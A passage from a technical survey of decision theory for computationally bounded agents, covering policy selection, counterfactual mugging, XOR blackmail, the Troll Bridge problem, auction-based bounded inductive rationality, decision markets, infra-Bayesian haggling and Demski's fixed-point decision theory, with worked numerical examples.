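Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives the agent no rule for choosing f. Richard Ngo asked whether a still earlier market could decide how to use the early one. Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against unwanted knowledge but also give more power to an even less sensible market. He thinks no general solution exists, for the same reason that agents who pool their heuristics cannot always avoid the unwanted facts that come with them. Demski would look to human intuitions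 about which facts to set aside. An AI could give control to beings that do not exist if it sets aside too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it sets aside too little.

Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the start and deciding immediately how to respond. Demski answered that the first prices are too poor for an agent to recognise one.

How much evidence an agent should ignore also depends on the predictor. Demski and colleagues consider a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, the probability is 11/12, and the agent would lose 83 cents on average by paying. But if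 Omega considers every series of practice tosses that might have occurred, the agent should ignore the tosses and always pay.

### Blackmail and the bridge

Choosing early also protects an agent against XOR blackmail. A blackmailer who can predict both the agent and a rare disaster sends a letter if exactly one of these is true: the disaster happens, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An evidential agent that has read the letter sees paying as good evidence that there is no disaster, so it pays. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1 percent and costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer demands $1,000. A policy of refusing loses $10,000 on average. A policy of paying loses $10,990, because it doesn't make the disaster less likely and it brings a letter 99 percent of the time, so an agent that decides by the early market's prices refuses.

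In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could explore by adopting NicerBot for a day, and its opponent could see this and cooperate. But *Predictable Exploration* notes that a shrewd opponent might defect anyway to hold out for a more generous policy. Demski also expects the outcome to change considerably if the two players decide using beliefs from different early days.

Policy selection appears to fail in the Troll Bridge problem, in which a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring. Suppose that by day f(n) there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent, which decides using the early market's prices, then crosses only when it explores, so the troll does blow up the bridge. The agent can therefore prove that if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if this statement is provable, it is true"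 also proves the statement. The market's prices therefore eventually reflect a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, even if they valued crossing correctly at first, and a slower f only delays this.

Demski, who credits the idea mainly to Eisenstat, had not checked the proof in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the initial wealth favoured crossing. Demski thought the trader would immediately lose its influence if the market priced proved sentences at 1, but conceded that prices that only moved towards 1 might block the proof. Appel's later enforcer, which keeps the agent crossing by buying contracts on success, is the kind of case Christiano had in mind.

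### Inductors that answer questions from later

In policy selection, an agent uses the early market to compare a limited set of policies. An agent that relied on its early beliefs more widely would need them to cover situations that nobody had listed in advance. In *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts on updateless decisions with limited computation, Diffractor (2024) looks for an inductor that can provide such beliefs.

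An ordinary inductor can't do this because its prices form a finite table. The number of entries grows polynomially with the day, while the number of possible questions about actions and situations grows exponentially with their length. Traders can also consult any price before placing an order, so the inductor has to find all the day's prices at once.

An early inductor that can answer new questions needs computing time to do so, and the later agent could exploit this by allowing too much. If the agent asks about the trillionth digit of π and sets no time limit, the early inductor will compute the digit. Its answer will then count against paying Omega, and the agent will lose the benefit of deferring to its early beliefs.

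Diffractor would give the early inductor thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. Asking about the quadrillionth digit instead of the trillionth adds only three zeros, so the inductor gets slightly more time, but far too little to compute either digit. The agent therefore pays. It does not pay if the question is whether 206,892,346 is even, because it knows the answer as soon as it has read the number. If Omega spends months naming the billionth digit as "1 + 1 + 1 + …", the agent has time to compute the digit and keeps its money.

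Under this rule, whether the agent pays depends on how hard the digit is to compute. One objection is that the difficulty doesn't matter, and that the agent should ask whether Omega already knew the digit when it made its commitment and would really have paid.

Diffractor imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, with sentences of length n on floor n, so that an inductor can price one sentence without pricing them all. A trader starts at the bottom each day. On each floor it can place bets, leave some money for the next day, and carry the rest upstairs. Its orders can depend only on prices from the same floor or lower ones, on the same day or earlier. To price a sentence of length 30, the inductor therefore solves a finite number of fixed-point problems for the first 30 floors. The trader can't overspend, because on each floor it has only the money it carried up and what it left there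 before.

This arrangement weakens some guarantees because traders cannot use the price of a long sentence to correct the price of a much shorter one. The early inductor may expect a bad outcome, assign a high probability to a good one when queried about a particular case, and still not revise its original expectation.

Prices of very long sentences are also unreliable. A trader who bets on these sentences waits a long time for its money, so it can trade only on rare days. Diffractor is fairly confident that prices on day n can be sensible for sentences up to any fixed multiple of n in length, but expects early beliefs about far longer sentences to be worthless. For decisions in the distant future, the agent should consult a more recent version of itself.

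The agent also needs a limit on how often it defers. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* separates an action's ordinary effects on the future from its apparent effects on the past and on other possible histories. Influence measures are meant to limit the weight of these apparent effects. In an ordinary market, however, traders can set extreme prices with fractions of a cent, so they could make countless situations seem to affect one another and lock the agent into terrible decisions. Diffractor suggests auctions that would require traders to put down real money to make such claims, but has not worked out how to run them.

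### Treating later prices as observations

Demski and colleagues prove that an idealised updateless agent that chooses its whole policy never strictly prefers a policy that rewrites the agent's decision rule. Garrabrant's agent lacked this stability. The proof assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, and that the agent has a usable prior and a definite list of possible observations.

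For an inductor, the natural observation is the whole list of prices on a later day. But a sentence that writes out such a list is longer than any sentence the market currently trades, so the market has no meaningful probability for it. In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Eisenstat adds beliefs about these long sentences to an inductor that already respects the logical connectives. He requires today's price of φ to equal

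Σ_Q (probability that tomorrow's price list is Q) × (price of φ in Q),

where Q runs over a finite set of rounded price lists. If two lists are equally likely and price φ at 0.8 and 0.2, for example, today's price must be 0.5. Each change in prices then counts as a Bayesian update on seeing the new list, and the modified market is still a logical inductor.

The requirement is too weak by itself. An inductor can meet it by giving probability zero to any change in tomorrow's prices, even if they then change. Demski and colleagues want two further conditions. Expected values should add up correctly even for quantities that the market doesn't yet trade, and an agent that believes a general statement should believe each of its instances, however long. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would make updateless decision theory work for an agent with limited computing power. Soto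 and Demski had already defined a version for logical inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues judge it "not a very good one", and it did not lead to a proof that the agent would keep its own decision rule.

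## Rewarding recommendations by their results

Policy selection still relies on a market's conditional prices from an earlier day, and the agent has to explore to keep those prices informative. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use conditional prices. Instead, programs recommend actions, and each program gains or loses influence according to what happens when the agent follows its recommendations.

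### Recommendations and promises

The agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each a finite set of options. In round t it picks one option and gives an estimate e_t of its reward, then receives the actual reward r_t, which is between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent passes up, so it doesn't need to define what reward they would have given.

A hypothesis is a program that, in each round, recommends an option and promises a reward h_t. The set of hypotheses usually contains every program that runs within some time limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions.

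The first condition is that the agent does not overestimate in the long run. It can be too optimistic in any number of rounds, but its average overestimate must have an upper limit of at most zero:

lim sup (1/T) · Σ_{t ≤ T} (e_t − r_t) ≤ 0 as T → ∞.

The second condition is that the agent covers every hypothesis in the set. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which h_t is greater than e_t. Either it does this only finitely often, or there is a set M of test rounds, in all of which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended, such that the hypothesis's record

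Σ_{t ∈ M, t ≤ T} (r_t − h_t)

falls without limit as T runs through the rounds of rejection. The agent may therefore keep rejecting a generous promise only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the rewards keep falling short.

Neither condition ensures good choices on its own. An agent that always takes the 5 and estimates its reward at 0 meets the first condition, because it never overestimates. Coverage forces its estimates up, and the first condition then requires its rewards to rise with them.

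The promises let the agent account for unequal tests. Without them, an agent that followed whichever hypothesis had earned the most per test could prefer a worse hypothesis that was tested when higher rewards were available. Suppose the agent can choose 0.2 or 0.4 on odd days and 0.6 or 0.9 on even days, and receives the number it chooses. If it tests "take the larger number" only on odd days and "take the smaller number" only on even days, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. With promises, the agent compares each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that day. "Take the larger number" can promise 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days and will never fall short.

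### An auction for control

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. The other hypotheses pay and receive nothing.

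Each hypothesis also gets an allowance. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, so one that has lost all its wealth will eventually be able to bid again. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. Since no hypothesis's wealth can fall below zero, the winners together cannot overpay by more than the allowances they have received. After 1,000 rounds the allowances total about 12.3, so the agent has overestimated by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

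The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in time, it could always recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting it without testing it, and so would fail the second condition.

Auctions among programs are older than logical induction. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces them to Holland's "bucket brigade" and Baum's "Hayek machine", in which programs bid for the right to act. In the paper's own multi-step version, the winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A program that spends its turn unlocking a door can earn money from the next program, which pays more to act once the door is open. Oesterheld and colleagues' agents consider only the reward of the current round, so they have no incentive to prepare for later rounds.

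### Bidding to take the 10

In the five-and-ten problem, the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends the 5 and promises 0.5, while hypothesis 2 recommends the 10 and promises 1. Both start with no wealth and receive the allowance above. The first six rounds, calculated for this illustration, are as follows.

| Round | Bid for the 5 | Bid for the 10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
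| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 (tie) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10 |

In round 5, hypothesis 2 pays 0.52 and receives 1. It can then afford to bid 1 in every later round and gets the whole bid back each time.

In the earlier market, the enforcer bet that the 10 was worth nothing, which kept the agent from taking it. In an auction, a hypothesis can make the same claim only by recommending the 10 and promising 0. That bid never wins, and it doesn't lower hypothesis 2's bid.

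To block the 10, a hypothesis has to win the auction for the 5 by promising 1, which means it pays 1 and receives 0.5. If it starts with a wealth of 99, wins every tie and gets no allowance, it can do this for 197 rounds before hypothesis 2 outbids it. The market's enforcer could go on forever because the market refunded its bets. With hypothesis 1's allowance and no starting wealth, a blocker could win about 30 of the first million rounds.

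Rewarding recommendations by their results fixes the untaken-action problem without a separate exploration rule, but it does not make experiments safe. If a hypothesis recommends a disastrous action and keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects from anything else, the agent must test it infinitely often. The objection to exploration in a world with traps therefore applies here too.

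### Decision markets

Economists and computer scientists know the enforcer's trick from decision markets. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines them as conditional prediction markets plus a rule for making the decision, so the Tesla board's two markets were an example. The obvious rule is to take the action with the best forecast.

That rule can reward a false forecast even if the scoring method would reward honesty in an ordinary prediction market. Suppose a forecaster knows that action X succeeds 60 percent of the time and action Y 10 percent, and loses the square of the forecast's error. An honest forecast leads the decision maker to choose X, and the forecaster loses 0.24 on average. If the forecaster claims that X succeeds only 5 percent of the time, the decision maker chooses Y, so nobody tests the claim about X, and the average loss is 0.09. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024)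 reports a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule that treats all actions alike solves this problem for a decision maker who always chooses the action with the best forecast.

One remedy is to choose at random, giving every action some chance. As *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the decision maker must then sometimes take actions with poor forecasts, a drawback that exploration shares. *Proxy Forecasting* instead pays forecasters for predicting something that can be observed whichever action the decision maker takes. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) similarly scores a recommendation against an outside outcome, even if nobody follows the recommendation. Neither method helps in the five-and-ten problem when the agent sees only the result of its own action.

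In *Joint Scoring Rules*, two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score, and the decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. In equilibrium, the decision maker then chooses the best action. The auction is similarly optimistic because only the highest bid counts, but it credits a hypothesis for the reward it brings rather than for the accuracy of a forecast.

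### Guaranteed and random payoffs

The first general theorem about these agents is that if one option always gives a reward of at least L_t when the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify the option and calculate L_t, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L_t. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly L_t. Its record never falls below zero on any set of tests, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. In the five-and-ten problem L_t is 1, so the agent takes the 10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds, however it runs its tests.

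A similar theorem covers lotteries. Suppose the agent can take a sure payment or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. If no efficient program can predict the digits, a sensible agent prefers a sure 0.6 to the bet, and the bet to a sure 0.4. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 gains about 0.01 per test on average, so the agent cannot justify rejecting it forever. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent averages at least the mean payoff of such a lottery, whether the payoffs are truly random or merely too hard to predict. The theorem assumes that no efficient program can select in advance a series of bets with a different average.

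In Newcomb's problem, the theorem on guarantees implies that the agent one-boxes if the predictor predicts every choice correctly, because one-boxing then always yields the million. In Garrabrant's version with such a predictor, taking the 5 always yields 0.105, so the agent takes the 5.

The same theorem leads to a low reward when the forecast is a market price available to the hypotheses. (This illustration is not from the paper.) At a price of p, taking the 10 yields (10 + 100p)/1000. If a hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises this amount, the reward always matches the promise, so the agent must average at least as much. It can do so only by taking the 10 nearly every day. The price then falls, and the agent ends up with about 0.01, like the agent that used conditional prices. Testing recommendations does not improve the result because it corrects false beliefs about the 10, and the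 agent in this problem had none.

Oesterheld and colleagues choose not to judge an agent by its regret, and one of their examples shows that minimising regret can mean choosing the smaller reward. An agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75, but the second would have given it 1. An agent that always takes the second gets only 0.25 but has no regret, because the first would have given it no more.

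### What two such agents can converge to

In a game, the theorem on guarantees sets a floor under each player's payoff. The floor is the most that the player can be sure of with one fixed action, whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is 1, which a player gets by always defecting. (Dividing the payoffs by 4 brings them into the range that the theory requires.)

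Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two-player games. If a joint distribution of play gives each player more than its floor, then there are distributions arbitrarily close to it that the frequencies of play of two boundedly rational inductive agents can converge to. The theorem covers mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, more than the floor.

The proof constructs the two agents. Suppose, for example, that both players estimate 2 in every round. In 99 percent of rounds they cooperate and test nothing. In the other 1 percent, one player tests either cooperating or defecting while the other defects, and the four combinations of tester and action are equally frequent. The tester follows every hypothesis that recommends the action and promises more than 2. It gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so each of these hypotheses loses more than 1 per test. Both players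 average 2.985, well above their estimates, and both meet the criterion.

If a hypothesis recommends cooperating and promises a reward of 2.9, following it would have earned at least that much in 99 percent of rounds. The player still rejects it, because the tests happen only when the other player defects. The criterion allows this because it doesn't require tests to be representative, and it forbids overestimating but not underestimating. The players also need a common signal for when to test. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, but not that two agents built separately would arrive at it.

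Many other distributions of outcomes also satisfy the theorem's condition. If one player always cooperates and the other does so half the time, the first averages 1.5 and the second 3.5. If both cooperate in 1 percent of rounds and both defect in the rest, each averages 1.02. The criterion does not favour any of these distributions over the others.

In this theorem, each agent learns to maximise only the current reward, whereas the folk theorem for repeated games depends on players who give up a reward now for a better one later. Fictitious play and regret-based learning also consider only the current round, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that both must converge to defection.

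The floor can be low. For Appel's weaker player in matching pennies, it is 0.01, the consolation prize for showing heads, so the theorem guarantees no more than that player already gets. The player would earn more by choosing randomly and unpredictably, but the theory does not assume that an agent can do this.

Two agents do better if both run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, including the same record of rewards. They then always make the same choice, so cooperating always earns each a reward of 3. By the theorem on guarantees, both must average at least 3, so they cooperate in all but a vanishing share of rounds. This conclusion also comes only from applying the theorem to this case, but it matches what happened when two agents used one inductor and always explored together.

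Giving the programs different player numbers can undo this, as it could for two users of one inductor, because the programs may then test different hypotheses in the same round. Every outcome the folk theorem allows is then possible again. A shared market could supply the common signal that the cooperative construction needs, but it could equally well coordinate the programs on the unequal outcome, with payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5.

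Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether they can strengthen the criterion to give coherent probabilities like those of logical inductors. They conjecture that a logical inductor with random or pseudo-random choices could be used to build one of their agents.

### Haggling over the outcome

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a forum post that expands a draft by Vanessa Kosoy, proposes a learning rule for repeated games that might narrow the range. The rule is meant to lead to Pareto-efficient outcomes, in which no player could do better without another doing worse. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open, and an agent judges each plan by the worst case that the hypothesis allows. A player can therefore learn something true about an opponent that is too complicated for it to model fully.

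Each player starts with a finite set of hypotheses about the others and a prior over them. It discards the hypotheses that its experience has contradicted. From those under which it expects the highest utility, it draws one at random according to the prior. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, then chooses again. The utility a player expects falls over time, much as two people lower their demands when they haggle. One hypothesis allows the others to do anything at all and so can never be contradicted, which means a player always has at least one hypothesis left.

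Under this rule, as in the auction, the player first tries whatever promises the highest reward. But here the player plans for the whole repeated game instead of the current round, and a single contradiction permanently eliminates a hypothesis.

The post proves a guarantee for one player. If some hypothesis in the player's set is true of the others' behaviour, then as the player becomes more patient, its utility approaches at least the level that hypothesis implies. The proof requires that the player can always return to the starting state of any hypothesis. This excludes an opponent who defects forever after one defection, because a single failed experiment would do permanent damage.

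The argument from this guarantee to cooperation is informal. It depends on "password" hypotheses, which hold that once the player has made a certain sequence of moves, the others will play their part in an efficient outcome as long as the player does. The players haven't agreed on any password, but if two of them happen to finish their passwords in the same round, each sees what it expected, and both continue. If one finishes in round 12 and the other in round 15, a wrong move by the second player in round 13 can make the first discard its hypothesis.

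The post conjectures that players will finish together before they run out of passwords if one outcome is best for everyone, the passwords vary enough in length, and each prior gives them enough weight. It treats the players' progress as random walks that should eventually meet, but doesn't calculate the probability rigorously.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder because each player prefers a different efficient outcome. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* expects that, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both players will begin by defecting in the hope of getting 3. When they don't get it, they lower their demands. If their priors are similar, they plausibly reach mutual cooperation. If one has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than the other, it probably ends up cooperating in some rounds while the other defects. If it has far fewer, it soon demands only 1, and both players will most likely defect.

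By the time their demands are compatible, the players may have used many of their passwords in failed attempts. If the outcome involves a repeating cycle of moves, they must also be at the same point in the cycle. The post suggests looser passwords as a remedy but does not prove that enough passwords would remain. It conjectures that every two-player game ends either close to a Pareto-efficient outcome or with one player getting only what it can guarantee itself while the other makes the best reply.

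If this is right, haggling leads to far fewer outcomes than the folk theorem allows. But the players' priors determine which efficient outcome they reach, as the order of the traders did in Chicken. A designer would have some reason to give an agent a slightly more stubborn prior than its opponent's, but a much more stubborn one could leave both players defecting.

With three players, haggling can fail to reach any efficient outcome. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they each get 2 and Charlie gets nothing. With any other requests, everyone gets nothing. All three start by asking for 3 and lower their demands at about the same rate. Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there, although all three would be better off with (3, 3, 1).

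In what Kosoy calls a "haggling equilibrium", groups of players have successively locked in strategies that guarantee their members' demands. She says that every two-player game has a Pareto-efficient haggling equilibrium, but she does not know whether this holds for more players. In a self-described "hardly impartial" review of the post, she calls the argument for convergence "pretty informal" and says that it is not yet a rigorous conjecture. She hopes that a proof could later extend to one-shot games between programs that can read each other's code, along the lines of Demski's logical time.

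## Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

The agents described so far settle their beliefs before they choose an action. But when a belief affects whether it comes true, more than one set of beliefs can be accurate. For example, two players may both be right whether they expect each other to defect or to cooperate. In Demski's fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), the agent chooses among the accurate sets of beliefs by expected utility.

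### Agents that predict themselves

In his 2020 talk, Garrabrant presented several programs that consult an inductor's predictions of their own actions. The simplest goes left if the price of "this agent goes left" is below 0.5, and right otherwise. If the price were above 0.6 on infinitely many days, a trader could sell a share on each of those days and never pay out, because the agent goes right at such prices. The price therefore tends to 0.5.

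The agent that interested him most copies a conditional prediction. It goes left with the probability that the market gives to "this agent goes left", conditional on the agent winning. In the talk's example, going left always wins and going right wins half the time. If the agent goes left with probability x, the probability that it went left given that it won is

x / (x + (1 − x)/2) = 2x / (1 + x).

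If the market's prices are accurate, x must already equal 2x/(1 + x), which is true only when x is 0 or 1. The agent's exploration rule excludes 0, so the agent goes left except when it explores. It need not improve gradually through 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on, the values that repeated use of the formula gives when starting from 0.5. Garrabrant concludes that it ends up behaving like the agent that compares its chances of winning.

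The probabilities 0 and 1 are fixed points here, meaning they remain accurate once the agent has acted on them. In this example, the exploration rule determines which one is selected. FixDT uses expected utility instead.

### Beliefs as maps

*FixDT* starts from stories in which magic works only for people who believe in it. An agent with an ordinary prior is stuck in such a world, because its prior either happens to include the belief or doesn't. Demski therefore represents a belief as a function b that takes a whole probability assignment p and returns another, b(p), which describes what would happen if the agent adopted p. The agent must then adopt a p that meets two constraints:

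- The epistemic constraint is that b(p) = p, so the agent's probabilities do not refute themselves.
- The instrumental constraint is that no other fixed point of b has a higher expected utility, where each fixed point's expected utility is calculated from its own probabilities.

In a case the philosopher Hilary Greaves described in 2013, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Every degree of confidence is therefore a fixed point, and Bob should choose complete confidence if he wants to reach the other side. An ordinary prior corresponds to a function that returns the same probabilities whatever probabilities the agent adopts, so there is only one fixed point and the agent has no choice to make.

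Greaves also considered a procedure in which a person repeatedly adjusts a belief to make it more accurate until no adjustment helps. A commenter on Demski's post noted that this procedure permits Bob any degree of confidence, and that the instrumental constraint could then select one. Demski replied that a procedure that converges on one fixed point makes it harder to choose among all the fixed points.

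Demski requires b to be continuous, as a trader's orders must be, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. He regards continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. Another option is to let b return a set of assignments, as in Christiano's earlier theory of self-referential probability.

### How the maps resemble traders

A trader reads the day's prices and places orders that push them up or down. Demski's functions similarly take probabilities and return adjusted ones. An agent can combine several of these functions by a weighted average, with weights that act like the traders' wealth.

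The functions can also express partial knowledge. Suppose one function sets the probability of X₁ to 1/5 and otherwise changes as little as possible, and another only rules out cases where X₁ and X₂ differ. Averaging two complete probability assignments would produce a compromise, but the average of these functions has a fixed point that satisfies both constraints. At that point, X₁ and X₂ are certain to agree and each has a probability of 1/5, whatever the weights. Demski says that no other fixed point exists, but this holds only if "both true" and "both false" have some probability to begin with. With equal weights, a probability of 0.1 for "only X₁ true" and 0.9 for "both false" is also a fixed point, because neither function can raise a probability from zero.

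A logical inductor's MarketMaker also looks for a fixed point, but it can stop at any price list that is close enough. An agent that follows FixDT has to find all the fixed points and compare them.

### Actions as predictions that come true

An agent that has chosen its probabilities normally still needs a second rule for choosing its actions. Demski removes the need for this rule by connecting the agent's actuators, such as a robot's motors, directly to its probabilities. For example, a motor might switch on when the probability of "the motor is on" exceeds 3/4. The belief that the motor is on and the belief that it is off are then both self-fulfilling, so the robot chooses its action by choosing between them.

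The theory no longer needs a special category of actions. A writer's fingers respond to what the writer expects them to type, just as troops respond to where a general expects them to go. Observations also fit the scheme, because a function can adjust the probabilities according to what it detects in the world. If that function has overwhelming weight, its effect resembles a Bayesian update.

Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference, though this calculation does not come from Demski's post. Suppose an actuator takes the 5 with a probability equal to the market price p of "the agent takes the 5". Every price is then a fixed point, with an expected utility of (10 + 95p)/1000. An agent that follows FixDT chooses a price of 1 and gets 0.105. The earlier agent got about 0.011 because it read the price first and treated it as a constant. The FixDT agent compares prices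 before settling on one, so the forecast changes along with the action.

The same reasoning applies to two players. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with probability x against an opponent who cooperates with probability y has an expected payoff of 1 − x + 3y. If the player believes that y always equals x, this becomes 1 + 2x, and the best fixed point is certain cooperation, worth 3. If both players believe this, both cooperate, and their beliefs are correct. If the player instead believes that y rises only k times as much as x, cooperation is better when k exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as for correlated exploration.

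Demski compares this to cooperation between programs that prove things about each other, but adds that it is little better than what evidential decision theory already offers to agents who believe their choices are correlated. He knows of no account of how agents would learn to cooperate in either of these ways.

### A false belief that no observation punishes

An agent that follows FixDT also has to learn which parts of the world respond to its probabilities. If a designer must supply that knowledge, removing the list of actions from the theory achieves little. To study how an agent might learn, Demski imagines a true function that describes how the world responds to each probability assignment. He assumes that this function is already among the agent's hypotheses, which is usually the easiest case for learning.

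The agent observes only events, not the true function's output for many probabilities, so it cannot fit a curve to that function. A natural rule is to give more weight to hypotheses that pushed the probabilities towards what happened. For example, if the agent gives an event a probability of 1/2, a hypothesis gives 1/3, and the event does not happen, that hypothesis gains weight.

Suppose the true function has a good fixed point and a bad one, and a false hypothesis pulls every probability halfway towards the bad one. If the agent gives the false hypothesis enough weight, the good fixed point disappears and the agent has to adopt the bad one. At the bad fixed point, the true and false hypotheses make the same accurate prediction, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other.

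An invented example of a motor with a smooth response shows how little weight this can require. The agent wants the motor on. When the agent assigns probability x to "on", the motor switches on with probability 3x² − 2x³, while the false hypothesis predicts a probability of x/2.

| Agent's probability of "on" | Actual probability of "on" | False hypothesis's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
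| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

If the false hypothesis has more than a fifth of the weight, the only fixed point of the average is 0, so the agent expects the motor to stay off, and it does. If the false hypothesis has only a tenth of the weight, the average has a fixed point at about 0.94. The motor then switches on 99 percent of the time, while the false hypothesis predicts 47 percent, so that hypothesis soon loses its weight. As with the enforcer in the five-and-ten problem, the starting weights determine whether the agent ever learns the truth.

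Demski notes the resemblance to the futarchy hack but doesn't propose a specific way to combine FixDT with Oesterheld's remedy for the hack. He calls his argument a sketch of reasons for pessimism, not a proof that learning is impossible.

The same difficulty can keep two similar agents defecting because they believe their choices are unrelated. Soto considers this difficulty the fundamental problem with FixDT. He adds that the agents will keep learning from mathematics and from games with others, so the outcome depends on whether they learn enough to stop defecting.

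One commenter thought Demski was asking too much. The commenter argued that doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes might create utopia, but nobody will ever find out, and nobody thinks worse of a decision theory for that. Demski accepted the comparison and said the difficulty may simply be how things are. The handstand differs from a robot's failure to discover its own motors, though, because the robot's designers would expect it to learn about them.

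### Attracting and repelling fixed points

Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. In the table, when an agent gives "on" a probability of 0.90, the motor switches on 97 percent of the time. Hypotheses that push the probability up gain weight, so the probability moves towards 1. The fixed point at 1 is therefore attracting, as is the one at 0. The fixed point at 0.5 is repelling. If the agent's probability is 0.55, the motor switches on 57 percent of the time. If the agent then moved to 0.57, the motor would switch on 60 percent of the time, and the probability would keep rising.

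Demski concludes that an agent may be able to learn the attracting fixed points even if it cannot learn the whole true function. This may not help much, because an attracting fixed point can be terrible even when a repelling one is excellent.

A reviewer of the post saw nothing wrong with using only attracting fixed points and sketched how an agent could learn what it controls. The agent observes two switches. It knows that it controls one and that the other behaves like a fair coin, but not which is which. The switch it controls responds to a probability x by going up with probability

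f(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 · ∛(2x − 1),

which pushes probabilities away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1. Suppose the agent wants both switches up. If it starts with equal weight on the two possibilities, the best fixed point gives each switch a probability of about 0.68 of going up. The switch that the agent controls then goes up about 85 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, so the record soon reveals which is which. As the evidence grows, the best fixed point for the controlled switch approaches 1, and the probability for the other approaches 0.5. (These percentages were calculated from the reviewer's formula.)

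If the formula has a cube instead of a cube root, the response pushes probabilities towards 0.5. The agent then has only one fixed point, at 0.5 for both switches, and never gains control. The sketch supports Demski's view that attracting fixed points are the learnable ones, at least in this small example.

The commenter with the banknote thought that agents could find repelling fixed points too. If probabilities move outwards everywhere around some region, there must be a fixed point inside it, and the agent could search there. Demski replied that to hold the market at such a point, a trader would need to know its exact location and have enough wealth to keep the price there. Even then, the trader would make no reliable profit and would eventually go broke. The commenter objected that once the agent adopts the fixed point, hypotheses that deny it make wrong predictions and should lose weight.

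Demski and the commenter may have had different rules for rewarding hypotheses in mind. In the motor example, the motor switches on half the time when the price is exactly 0.5, so any bet at that price breaks even on average, including the false hypothesis's bet that the price is too high. This supports Demski. But if each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to the accuracy of its own prediction, the false hypothesis, which predicts 0.25, does worse than the true function, which predicts 0.50. This supports the commenter, although the agent must still reach the fixed point before this comparison applies.

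### Actuators and reports biased towards success

Whether a fixed point attracts or repels depends on how the world responds to the agent's beliefs, so a designer could build actuators that are easy to learn. An actuator that copies the agent's probabilities is not easy to learn, because it makes every probability a fixed point but none of them attracts.

Demski borrows a possible improvement from active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to fulfil predictions that are biased towards success. The actuator would take the agent's probabilities for its actions, shift them towards actions with better outcomes, and act on the result. Only the best actions would then be stable. Garrabrant's agent that copies its prediction conditional on winning works similarly, since its formula raises a probability of 0.50 for the better action to 0.67.

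He objects that the actuator now needs information about which outcomes are better and which actions lead to them. The stronger the bias, the more good fixed points the agent can learn, so a designer might as well have the actuator choose the best action given the agent's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory with the actuator making the decision instead of the agent.

The agent could instead bias the probabilities it reports. Demski imagines a television network whose forecasts of bank runs can cause or prevent them. The network reports only forecasts it expects to be accurate, and if several would be, it picks the one with the fewest bank runs. But about 5 percent more runs occur than it forecasts, so its honest forecasts keep rising. If it forecasts 100 runs in one week and uses each week's total as the next week's forecast, the forecasts grow to 105, 110 and 116. Zero bank runs is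 a repelling fixed point, which means that a forecast of zero would be accurate, but forecasts that start even slightly above zero move away from it.

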